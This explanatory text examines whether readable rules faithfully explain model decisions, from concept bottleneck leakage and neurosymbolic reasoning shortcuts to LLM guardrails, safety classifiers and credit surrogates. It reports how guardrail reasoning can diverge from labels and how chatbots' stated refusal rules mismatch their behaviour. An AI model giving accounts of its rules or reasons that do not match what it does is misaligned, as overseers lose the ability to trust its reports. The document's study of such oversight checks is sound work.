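The rulings allow some secrecy, since a driver can understand and dispute an accusation without receiving the model's code or every threshold. They are less helpful to the shopper whose $400 camera order failed, who would struggle to show that the refusal had a comparably serious effect.

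## Rules applied to learned concepts

Radar's blocking rule tests a single risk score, which a merchant cannot check. In other systems, a neural network first turns the raw input into several named concepts, such as "has wings" or "this digit is a 3", and a readable rule or formula then uses those concepts to make the decision. Anyone can check a concept like "has wings" by looking at the photograph. The rule or formula decides every case, so coverage is 100%, and it appears to explain the decision completely.

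Researchers have tested such systems on data that included the true concepts. Few lenders or payment companies have a record of what their model's intermediate steps should have been, so these tests give unusually well-controlled evidence on whether a readable last step explains the whole decision.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a model predicts a set of concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. A person could read the bird model's last step, which was a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The x-ray model's last step was a small neural network,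 so only that model's concepts were readable.

The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the last step learns from the true concept values that people recorded.
- In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the last step then learns from its outputs.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

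With a small λ, joint training puts little weight on keeping the concepts accurate.

The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got individual concepts wrong only about 3% of the time. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

The design also lets a user correct a concept and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the x-ray model's predicted concepts with the true values, its typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a version trained with a very small λ, inserting the true values slightly increased the error, because the model's last step had learned to use the concept scores as measures of something other than the named concepts.

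### Information hidden in the decimals

Concept scores are usually decimals between 0 and 1, and small differences between them can carry extra information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with cats and dogs. Suppose a network gives every cat 0.95 for "fur" and 0.93 for "tail", and every dog 0.93 for "fur" and 0.95 for "tail". A last step that subtracts the second score from the first gets +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, so it is always right. The formula is readable and both concepts are correct, but "it has fur and a tail" does not explain why the model chose "cat", because the same is true of the dogs. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not mention, and the last step uses it.

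Leakage can occur even when the concept network was never trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The true concept values were always "no", so guessing from them would be right only 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time. A score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary for "4" or "5", so it also preserves some information about the image's general shape.

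In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The concepts covered only the first two numbers. Their true signs determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label depends on the third number, so a model using only the true signs has to guess and can be at most 75% accurate overall. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, because the two concept scores also carried information about the third number. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. By that definition, leakage here was more than 15 percentage points.

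Havasi and colleagues compared models that pass on decimals with models that pass on only yes or no. The results for birds include a yes-or-no model that predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account:

| Bird model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Decimals, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
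| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

A model that was right 97% of the time on each concept, with independent errors, would get all 112 concepts right for only about 3% of photographs. The first row is therefore compatible with the low average error that Koh and colleagues reported for the same λ. The first and last models still identified species about equally well, although the first almost never got every concept right and the last usually did.

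When the researchers inserted true concept values, the jointly trained decimal models performed worse and the yes-or-no models performed better. Using yes-or-no values also did not necessarily reduce accuracy. When predicting a warning score from hospital records using 22 concepts such as "severe fever", the sequential yes-or-no model was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the best decimal model.

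However, rounding does not always remove the extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding to yes-or-no values brought accuracy back to near 50% on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of digit images, so the concepts had no meaning a person could name. With 100 of these concepts, yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and decimal values did so with 92%. Many random concepts together can reveal a lot about an image, even though each one reveals little.

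### Whether a wing score depends on the wing

The bird experiments have another weakness. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, to reduce errors in the original annotations. A network can therefore score perfectly on every concept by recognising the species and reproducing its labels, including those for features not visible in the photograph.

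In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) went back to the annotations of individual photographs. Classifiers given these annotations identified only 37.5% of the birds, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. A single person annotated each photograph and made mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the gap still needs an explanation.

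Part of it came from information that users don't see. In a concept embedding model, each concept is a list of numbers, but the user sees only a single score summarising it. One such model, trained on the individual annotations, identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier identified 52.2% from the displayed scores, and 38.8% after the researchers rounded those scores to yes or no. When they trained the model on the shared species labels instead, rounding made almost no difference (69.7% and 69.5%), because the pattern of yes-or-no answers was enough to identify the species.

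The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had about half that effect. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change in them.

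Restricting a network to small patches of the image reduced the accuracy of species predictions based on its concept scores from 72% to 43%. After training on species labels, the network still predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head, which is a good clue to the species. A readable formula that gives weight to "red wing" may therefore depend on the shape of the head.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so some leakage is often necessary for accuracy. For example, a list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. In this view, leakage is benign if developers also train the model to answer well when someone supplies the true concepts. This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a tool that experts will correct, but it is less convincing for explanations,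 because the reader still can't see what the extra information was. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list prevents even a model without leakage from fully explaining its predictions. That seems too strong for a model whose last step uses only yes-or-no concepts. Such a model may be less accurate, but the reader can see everything the last step used.

Measures of leakage also need careful interpretation, because a low score can mean that the model does not use its concepts to decide. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. The measure was 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0982 for a concept embedding model. A third design scored 0.0017, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

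### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

The models above learn the weights of their last step. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, often use a rule that people write in advance. Their training examples usually include the correct answers but not the concepts. This allows a different failure, in which the network learns concepts that satisfy the rule but do not match their names.

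Suppose the input is a picture of two symbols, each 0 or 1, and the rule is "output 1 when exactly one of the two symbols is 1". The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True symbols | Network's reading | Rule's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system gets every answer right while misreading every symbol. For the second picture, it would explain its answer by saying that the first symbol is 1 and the second is 0, and both statements are false. More examples would not help, because the table already covers every possible input. A removal test would not reveal the problem either, because the rule does produce every answer.

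*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines such a result as a reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training answers as well as any model could, but its concepts do not match the true ones. The mismatch can become dangerous when developers reuse the concepts. In one of the paper's examples, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car still always stops when it should. If developers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

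They count shortcuts by counting every reading of the inputs that gives the right answers and subtracting the intended one. In the two-symbol example, each of the four inputs has two readings that produce the correct output, so a network that can interpret the whole picture at once has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 successful readings, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the network must read each symbol separately, only the intended reading and the full swap remain.

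Marconato and colleagues tested a version with three symbols, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would make every answer wrong, so a network that reads every position in the same way cannot use that shortcut. The researchers trained 30 accurate models with each of three methods. All of the models learned shortcuts, but none did when the researchers made them read each symbol separately.

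That remedy was not enough when the training data left out many combinations. In one task, models had to add two handwritten digits but were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. One method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits. Adding labels for some digits and a penalty that favored using the full range of digits raised the digit score to 98.6% for one method but only 41.5% for another. In a related task, training models to predict both the sum and the product of the same digits raised the digit score above 98% for all three methods, because few wrong readings satisfy both rules.

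Shortcuts also appeared in real driving scenes, where a system used 21 concepts to choose actions such as stopping or turning left. It scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%, so a developer who selected models by action score alone would have chosen the one with the lower concept score.

Later work has looked for easier remedies. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If exchanging two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, as exchanging 1 and 2 does in one of its addition problems, training on the rules cannot distinguish them. Developers could check for such symmetries before training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method based on prototypes, which are representative points for each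 concept. The method needs very few concept labels and learned better concepts in arithmetic and driving tasks. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes the rules and constraints in a single matrix and finds that how developers connect the rules to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts arise.

### Checking the concepts

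Developers can check these systems by rounding the concept scores to yes or no, by inserting true concept values, and by measuring the accuracy of the concepts separately from that of the answers. The cat-and-dog formula and the swapped symbols respond differently to each check. The table assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs:

| Check | Cat-and-dog formula | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Round the scores | Answers fall to 50% right | Answers stay 100% right |
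| Insert all true values | Answers fall to 50% right | Answers stay 100% right |
| Insert the true value of the first concept only | Answers fall to 50% right | Answers fall to 0% right |
| Compare the rounded concepts with the truth | 100% right | 0% right |

Inserting all the true values at once doesn't reveal the swap, because the rule gives the correct output for the true symbols. Correcting only one symbol does reveal it. If the true symbols are 1 and 0, the network reads them as 0 and 1. Correcting only the first gives 1 and 1, for which the rule outputs 0 instead of 1. Developers should therefore insert true values one at a time as well as all together.

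The inserted value can affect the result when the last step takes something other than a yes or no. The last step of the joint bird model used raw scores with no fixed maximum, so Koh and colleagues had to represent "yes" with a score near the top of the range seen in training. A different score might have changed how well the corrections worked.

Measuring concept accuracy separately is the most direct check for shortcuts, but it needs labels from people who looked at the individual case. With labels copied from the answer, like the shared species lists, a network could score well just by recognising the species. The same check is useful whenever a model, including a language model, judges whether a rule's conditions are met.

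### When the account is faithful

A concept-based explanation is faithful to the last step when that step is readable, receives only yes-or-no concepts and has no other access to the input. The concept names are also faithful only if tests on individual cases show that the concepts respond to what they name. Havasi and colleagues' yes-or-no models come close to meeting these conditions, since their answers improved when the researchers corrected the concepts. But their last step was a small neural network, so a reader could see which concepts it used but not how it combined them.

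A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the patient or the bird. Any nurse can follow the hospital warning score, which adds three points for severe hypotension and one for mild fever, but the best model in that experiment predicted all 22 concepts correctly only 41% of the time. If the model mistakenly detects severe hypotension and adds three points, "severe hypotension" is the true reason for the high score even though the patient does not have it. A nurse can find the error by checking the patient's blood pressure, but the explanation does not show why the network made it.

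Incomplete lists of concepts require a compromise. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself, so that the missing information does not have to leak through the named ones. They then estimate how complete the named concepts are:

completeness = information about the answer in the named concepts / information about the answer in the named concepts and the input together

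A value of 1 means that the input adds no information about the answer beyond what the named concepts provide. If the value is lower, developers can switch off the side channel, which usually reduces accuracy but leaves only named concepts in the decision. They can also keep it on and tell users that the named concepts explain only part of the answer.

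## Language-model guardrails whose conditions a model judges

A guardrail is a check around a language model that can block, change or redirect its inputs and outputs. Developers often write guardrails as readable rules, such as "if a customer asks for legal advice, suggest a lawyer". To apply this rule, the system must determine whether a customer is asking for legal advice. When a language model makes that judgement, the guardrail resembles the bird classifiers, whose readable formulas depended on a network's judgement of each photograph.

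### What evaluates the condition

Software can check some conditions without judgement, such as whether a message contains a banned word, an answer has the required format, or an employee may issue refunds. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends ordinary rule-based code for jobs like checking a password, which depend on individual characters rather than meaning. If an employee without refund permission tells a chatbot to issue a refund and the software stops it, the missing permission is the whole reason. Anyone with the rule and the list of permissions would get the same result.

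Exact checks can still make bad decisions. A word list that includes "kill" will block a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. The rule accurately explains this refusal, even though the refusal is a mistake. Developers use models because a model can take the meaning into account, but the rule alone then no longer explains the outcome.

| What evaluates the condition | Example | What the rule leaves unexplained |
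|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Block messages that contain a listed word | Nothing |
| A model identifies the user's intent, and a written flow sets the response | If the user asks about politics, decline | Why the model identified that intent |
| A model reads a policy and labels the content | Remove posts that offer or request game cheats | How the model applied the policy |

### NeMo Guardrails, step by step

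NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. Developers use it to write short conversation scripts called flows. For example, a flow might specify that when a user greets the chatbot, it returns the greeting and asks how the user is. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the toolkit, describes the toolkit's rules as interpretable and independent of the underlying language model.

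NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* follows a message through the system:

1. The model turns the message into a standard phrase. To help it, the toolkit finds the five most similar messages among the developer's examples and shows them to the model with their phrases. "Hello!" becomes "express greeting".
2. The toolkit looks for a flow that matches the phrase. If it finds one, the flow sets the next step. If not, the model proposes a next step.
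3. If the developer has written a reply for that step, the toolkit uses it word for word. Otherwise the model writes the reply.

"Hello!" needs one call to the model because the developer had written both a flow and the replies. "What is the capital of France?" needs three. The model labels the question "ask general question", proposes the step "response for general question" because no written flow applies, and writes the answer. The conversation history has the same layout in both cases, so a reader who saw only the history could mistake "response for general question" for a rule that somebody had written. The two cases can be told apart from the separate list of model calls.

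Written flows take priority over the model's proposals, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*. A developer could therefore measure coverage as the share of messages that a flow handles. Even at 100% coverage, the model would still have chosen the phrase that selected each flow.

Rebedea and colleagues tested how well several models chose phrases for 231 banking questions covering 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the expected phrase for 77% of the questions, and a small open model, dolly-v2-3b, did so for 32%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 38%, partly because it produced its own wordings, and reached 73% when the software also accepted phrases with a similar meaning. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The written rules were the same in each test, so a guardrail's behavior depends on the model that processes the messages as well as on the flows.

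The results also depend on the developer's examples. With the full set, text-davinci-003 produced the expected phrase for 77% of the questions and chose the right next step for 83%. With only one example per phrase, the 77% fell to 50%. Even with the full set, the chatbot took the right step after the model had produced an unexpected phrase for at least 6% of the questions. The log for such a conversation would show a correct response with a questionable reason.

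### Two wordings of one question

NVIDIA's architecture guide describes a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report. The developer's examples pair "What is this month's unemployment rate?" with the phrase "ask about headline numbers", and a question about the number of long-term unemployed people with "ask about household survey data". When a user asks how many unemployed people there were in March, the model chooses "ask about headline numbers".

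A second user might ask, "How many unemployed individuals were reported for March?" She wants the same figure, but her wording is closer to the example about long-term unemployment, so the model could choose the other phrase. Suppose the developer has written a different flow for each:

| Question | Standard phrase | What the flow does |
|---|---|---|
| "How many unemployed people were there in March?" | Ask about headline numbers | Answers from the report |
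| "How many unemployed individuals were reported for March?" | Ask about household survey data | Refers the user to the statistics office |

The log would correctly record that the second user's message received the phrase "ask about household survey data" and that the matching flow refers such questions elsewhere. The phrase is defensible, since the US government counts unemployed people through a household survey. But the log would not show why the first user got a figure and the second did not. Adding the second user's wording to the examples for "headline numbers" would probably fix the inconsistency, while rewriting the flows would fix it only if the developer treated both phrases alike.

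The developer has a fair chance of finding this because the toolkit also saves the full text it sent to the model, including the five examples. However, that text doesn't show why the model chose one phrase over another.

Some flows depend on a model's score, much like Radar's blocking rule. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the software checks a drafted answer against the facts and removes it if the accuracy score is below 0.5. The original toolkit's moderation checks ask a language model a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" A rule that removes harmful replies therefore removes the replies that the model judges harmful.

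The share of refusals that such checks produce depends heavily on the underlying chatbot. Rebedea and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 93 of the harmful requests without any checks and about 99 with checks on both inputs and outputs, so the checks were necessary for only about six refusals. With text-davinci-003, the same checks raised the total from 24 to 97, so they were necessary for about 73. A message that cites the moderation check would therefore explain text-davinci-003's refusals much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

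### Classifiers that read a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download and use as policy-reading classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy. For example, a games forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews.

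Older safety classifiers don't take the policy as input. People label thousands of examples according to it, and the classifier learns patterns that separate permitted examples from forbidden ones. A forum that published its policy to explain the classifier's decisions would be publishing the instructions it gave the labellers. If most of the forbidden examples happened to mention one game, the classifier might have learned to score posts about that game as more likely to be forbidden.

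Supplying the policy directly lets developers change a sentence and apply the new version at once, whereas an older classifier needs new labels and more training. Moderators, users or auditors can read the same text the model received. OpenAI recommends the approach where harms change quickly or where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and often launches new products under strict policies that it adjusts as it learns about the risks.

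But reading the policy shows only what the model received, not how the model applied it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of three tests. In the first, the model had to label content under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. For the other two, the report gives F1 scores.

| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
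|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safeguard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column makes the models look less accurate than they are on any single policy, because small error rates compound across policies, as they did across the 112 bird concepts. A model that is 90% accurate on each of seven policies could get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used. Even so, a reader who knew the policies and applied them correctly would have mispredicted at least one of the larger model's labels in more than half of the cases.

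Written policies also have practical limits. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. The rest is never checked against the written policy. The system allows that content because a small classifier decided it needed no closer look, so it would be wrong to explain the decision by saying the content complied with the policy.

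The reasoning is not a dependable record either. OpenAI warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. The company put no direct training pressure on the reasoning, which was probably sensible, because a model trained to write reasoning that looks good might learn to cite the policy regardless of what drove its decision. But as a result, moderators cannot simply copy the reasoning into a notice to a user.

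### Whether the label follows from the reasoning

Moderators can at least check whether the policy, the reasoning and the label agree. Take a forum whose policy is to remove posts that offer or request cheats and to allow other discussion of cheating:

| Post | Classifier's reasoning | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to appeal a ban for cheating | It neither offers nor requests a cheat | Allow | None |
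| Asks how to appeal a ban for cheating | It neither offers nor requests a cheat | Remove | The label contradicts the reasoning |
| Asks how to appeal a ban for cheating | Cheating spoils games for other players | Remove | The reasoning ignores the policy |
| Offers a cheat for $10 | It offers a cheat | Allow | The label contradicts the reasoning |

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, call the mistake in the second row over-enforcement and the one in the last row under-enforcement. They score guardrails on two requirements, that the reasoning applies the policy correctly (grounding) and that the label follows from the reasoning (entailment). A language model acts as judge, and the overall score is a weighted average:

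consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

The researchers then tried to train more consistent guardrails. A large model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote reasoning for examples whose correct labels it had been given, and the researchers kept only the examples that scored well for consistency. They trained small models on these. In a second stage, they found the internal components that most affected the reasoning and the label, and trained each model to keep the two sets working together as they did in the consistent examples. They tested the results on ten public benchmarks. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the averages on the five benchmarks of user requests were:

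| Version | F1 | Consistency (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9% | 8.02 |
| Second stage only | 75.9% | 9.13 |
| Filtered reasoning only | 81.1% | 9.11 |
| Both | 81.6% | 9.39 |

The two middle versions were almost equally consistent, but their F1 scores differed by about five points. A guardrail can follow its own reasoning closely and still be wrong. In a separate comparison, a common training method based on preferred answers scored higher for consistency than the full method (9.65 against 9.36) but had a slightly lower F1.

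Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases. A more basic limit is that the judge is given only text, so a classifier that had in effect settled on its label before writing its reasoning could still score 10. A mismatch is better evidence than a match, because reasoning that supports allowing a post cannot fully explain a decision to remove it.

Another approach is to switch the reasoning off and see whether the label changes. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail at the US bank Capital One that can label content with written reasoning, without it, or with reasoning only for policies it predicts will be difficult. Its average F1 was 89.3% without reasoning and 89.7% with it, which might suggest that the reasoning had almost no effect.

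That average combines changes in both directions. During training, the researchers took cases in which the guardrail had chosen to reason and asked for a second verdict without reasoning. Towards the end, reasoning had changed about 23% of these verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the second verdict came from a separate random sample. In the remaining 60% or so, the guardrail reached the same verdict without written reasoning, so it did not need the reasoning to reach that verdict.

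Longer reasoning did not make gpt-oss-safeguard more accurate in the same study. The smaller model's average F1 was 90.5% at low reasoning effort, 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high, while the time per example rose from 8 to 63 seconds. Moderators may therefore be wrong to trust a decision more because it comes with a longer analysis.

### Guardrails that quote their evidence

A guardrail's decision to block a request can also be explained by quoting the words that led to it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier that labels a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain the label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a larger guardrail, ARBITER, that writes a short argument that the request is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares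 them and chooses one. It then outputs a label and, for unsafe requests, a list of exact phrases from the request.

Quoted phrases are easier to test than a paragraph of reasoning, because researchers can delete them and run the guardrail again. Islam and colleagues did this with requests that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe. They tested three versions of ARBITER, each trained on a different dataset, on all three datasets. Before any deletion, the average estimated probability that a request was unsafe was 0.99 for every combination of version and dataset. Deleting the first quoted phrase lowered it to between 0.47 and 0.88, and deleting all of them lowered it to between 0.19 and 0.56.

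The quoted phrases clearly affected the label. This is a comprehensiveness test, like the one for credit models that deletes the named features. But the researchers did not delete other words for comparison, so the results don't show that the quoted phrases mattered more than the rest of the request. In the combination with the figure of 0.56, ARBITER still leaned towards "unsafe" on average after the researchers had deleted every phrase it cited, so something it had not cited must have contributed.

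The written comparisons of the two arguments did less well. Two people read 200 of them and found that about 85% agreed with the final label. Islam and colleagues regard this as strong consistency, but a user who received the comparison as an explanation would get one that contradicted the label or was unclear about one time in seven. The named winner matched the label in 99.5% of cases, so nearly all of the problems arose between the comparison and the named winner. ARBITER limits each comparison to 40 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut some off before they reached a conclusion.

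### Exact logic applied to a model's translation

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic for the final judgement. An employer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into formal rules and a list of variables, which staff can review and correct. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, several language models translate the question and the answer into values for those variables. A solver, a program that applies logic exactly, then checks the answer against the rules.

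In one of AWS's examples, the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that he works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that he is eligible. The models record "full-time: true", "months: 18" and "eligible: true". The solver returns "valid" and cites the rule.

The solver's work is sound, but AWS warns that the translation may contain errors. If the variable for length of service has a vague description, the models may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months. Suppose they record 2 instead, for a full-time employee, and suppose the employer has added a second rule that nobody else is eligible. The solver would then return these results:

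| Months recorded | Chatbot answers "eligible" | Chatbot answers "not eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Valid | Invalid |
| 2 | Invalid | Valid |

In the bottom row, the solver rejects the true answer and proves the false one. The solver is working correctly, because the false answer follows from the rules and the recorded values. Without the second rule, the solver would return "satisfiable" for both answers when 2 months is recorded, meaning that the rules do not determine the answer.

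The proof is still a better explanation than a policy-reading classifier's reasoning, because the result includes the recorded values. Anyone who compares "2 years" with "2 months" can see where the error arose. The solver also receives only those values, so it cannot use the kind of hidden information that leaks through decimal concept scores.

AWS measures confidence in a translation by the share of models that produced an equivalent one. A score of 1.0 means all the models agreed, but they could all have misread the sentence in the same way. Customers set the minimum agreement they will accept. A higher minimum sends more messages back as ambiguous, while a lower one lets through more wrong translations.

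"Valid" also applies only to what the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checks might find the claim valid. They would probably list the fake note as untranslated, but users would not see that warning if the application displayed only the word "valid". The checks only return results, and the customer's application determines what to do with them, so a complete explanation of a blocked answer has to include the application's rule.

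AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure is a best case and does not measure how often the checks catch incorrect responses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools to help customers improve their policies and acknowledges that the results depend on how well a policy is defined.

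### Rules that models state about themselves

Chatbots also refuse requests because of their training, without any separate guardrail. These refusals may not involve any written rule, but a chatbot will often give a clear list of its rules when a user asks. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether four models followed the rules they listed.

For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request, Mittal asked the models when they would refuse, when they would comply and whether context mattered. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), rules with exceptions, and answers too vague to test. The models then responded to requests from public benchmarks in separate conversations, yielding 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable predictions that matched what the model did.

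| Model | Absolute rules | Too vague to test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.245 |

The two models that described the most rules as absolute followed their rules least. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, but the score excludes the categories in which it refused to describe its policy. When Mittal reduced the score in proportion to the missing categories, it fell to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's. All four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, so one model's description is a poor predictor of another's.

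DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing. It then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked, and it complied with all ten of the original test requests in that category. Few people would consider the post dangerous, but the stated rule would have misled anyone who used it to predict the chatbot's behavior.

The audit probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Mittal notes that the structured questions may have pushed the models to make firmer commitments than they otherwise would have. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also both the judge and one of the models tested. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with how it sorted the rules in 86.7% of cases, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the scores may not apply to current ones. Still, developers sometimes use models' descriptions of their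 own rules in documentation, and the audit gives them good reason to test those descriptions first.

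## Checking published rules against many decisions

Suppose a lender publishes five rules and claims they describe how its model treats applicants. A consumer group can't examine the model, but 10,000 applicants have shared their application details and the lender's decisions with the group. The group can apply the rules to all 10,000 applications and count how often the results match the lender's decisions.

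Rules of this kind form a surrogate, which imitates the model but, unlike a hybrid rule set, makes no decisions. They are useful as an explanation only as far as they match the model.

### Fitting rules to a model

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed a method that fits a separate small surrogate around each case. In one of their examples, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the model refuses. The method explains the refusal in four steps:

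1. A search program copies the application many times and varies the copies, by swapping values between them or drawing new ones at random. It submits the variants to the model and keeps those that most resemble the original, half of them refused and half approved.
2. The program fits a decision tree to the model's answers for these variants, of which there were 1,000 in the experiments.
3. The path that the real application takes through the tree becomes the rule: deny if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000.
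4. The program looks at the paths that end in approval and reports those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. In the example, he could be over 25 and ask for 5,000 or less, or he could have a clerk's job and a car.

The rule describes the tree's decision, which may differ from the model's. On German credit records, the tree matched the model's decision for the applicant in question 92.5% of the time. In the other 7.5% of cases, the rule would have explained a decision the model had not made. A single tree for all the applicants matched the model less often, 88.0% of the time.

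The method requires unlimited queries to the model. This is realistic for the lender, or for an expert given access by a court, but not for the consumer group. The group could instead fit a tree to real applicants with similar records, but when Guidotti and colleagues tried this with the 100 nearest cases, the results were worse than with invented ones. The group can more easily test rules that the lender has already published.

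### What an average hides

If the lender's five rules give the wrong answer for 500 of the 10,000 applicants, their fidelity (the share of decisions on which they match the model) is 95%. But suppose that 1,000 of the applicants are immigrants and that 400 of the 500 mismatches concern them:

| | 1,000 immigrants | 9,000 others | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Fidelity | 60% | 98.9% | 95% |
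| The model approves | 400 (40%) | 7,200 (80%) | 7,600 (76%) |
| The rules would approve | 800 (80%) | 7,200 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Share of refused applicants whom the rules would approve | 66.7% | 2.8% | 18.8% |

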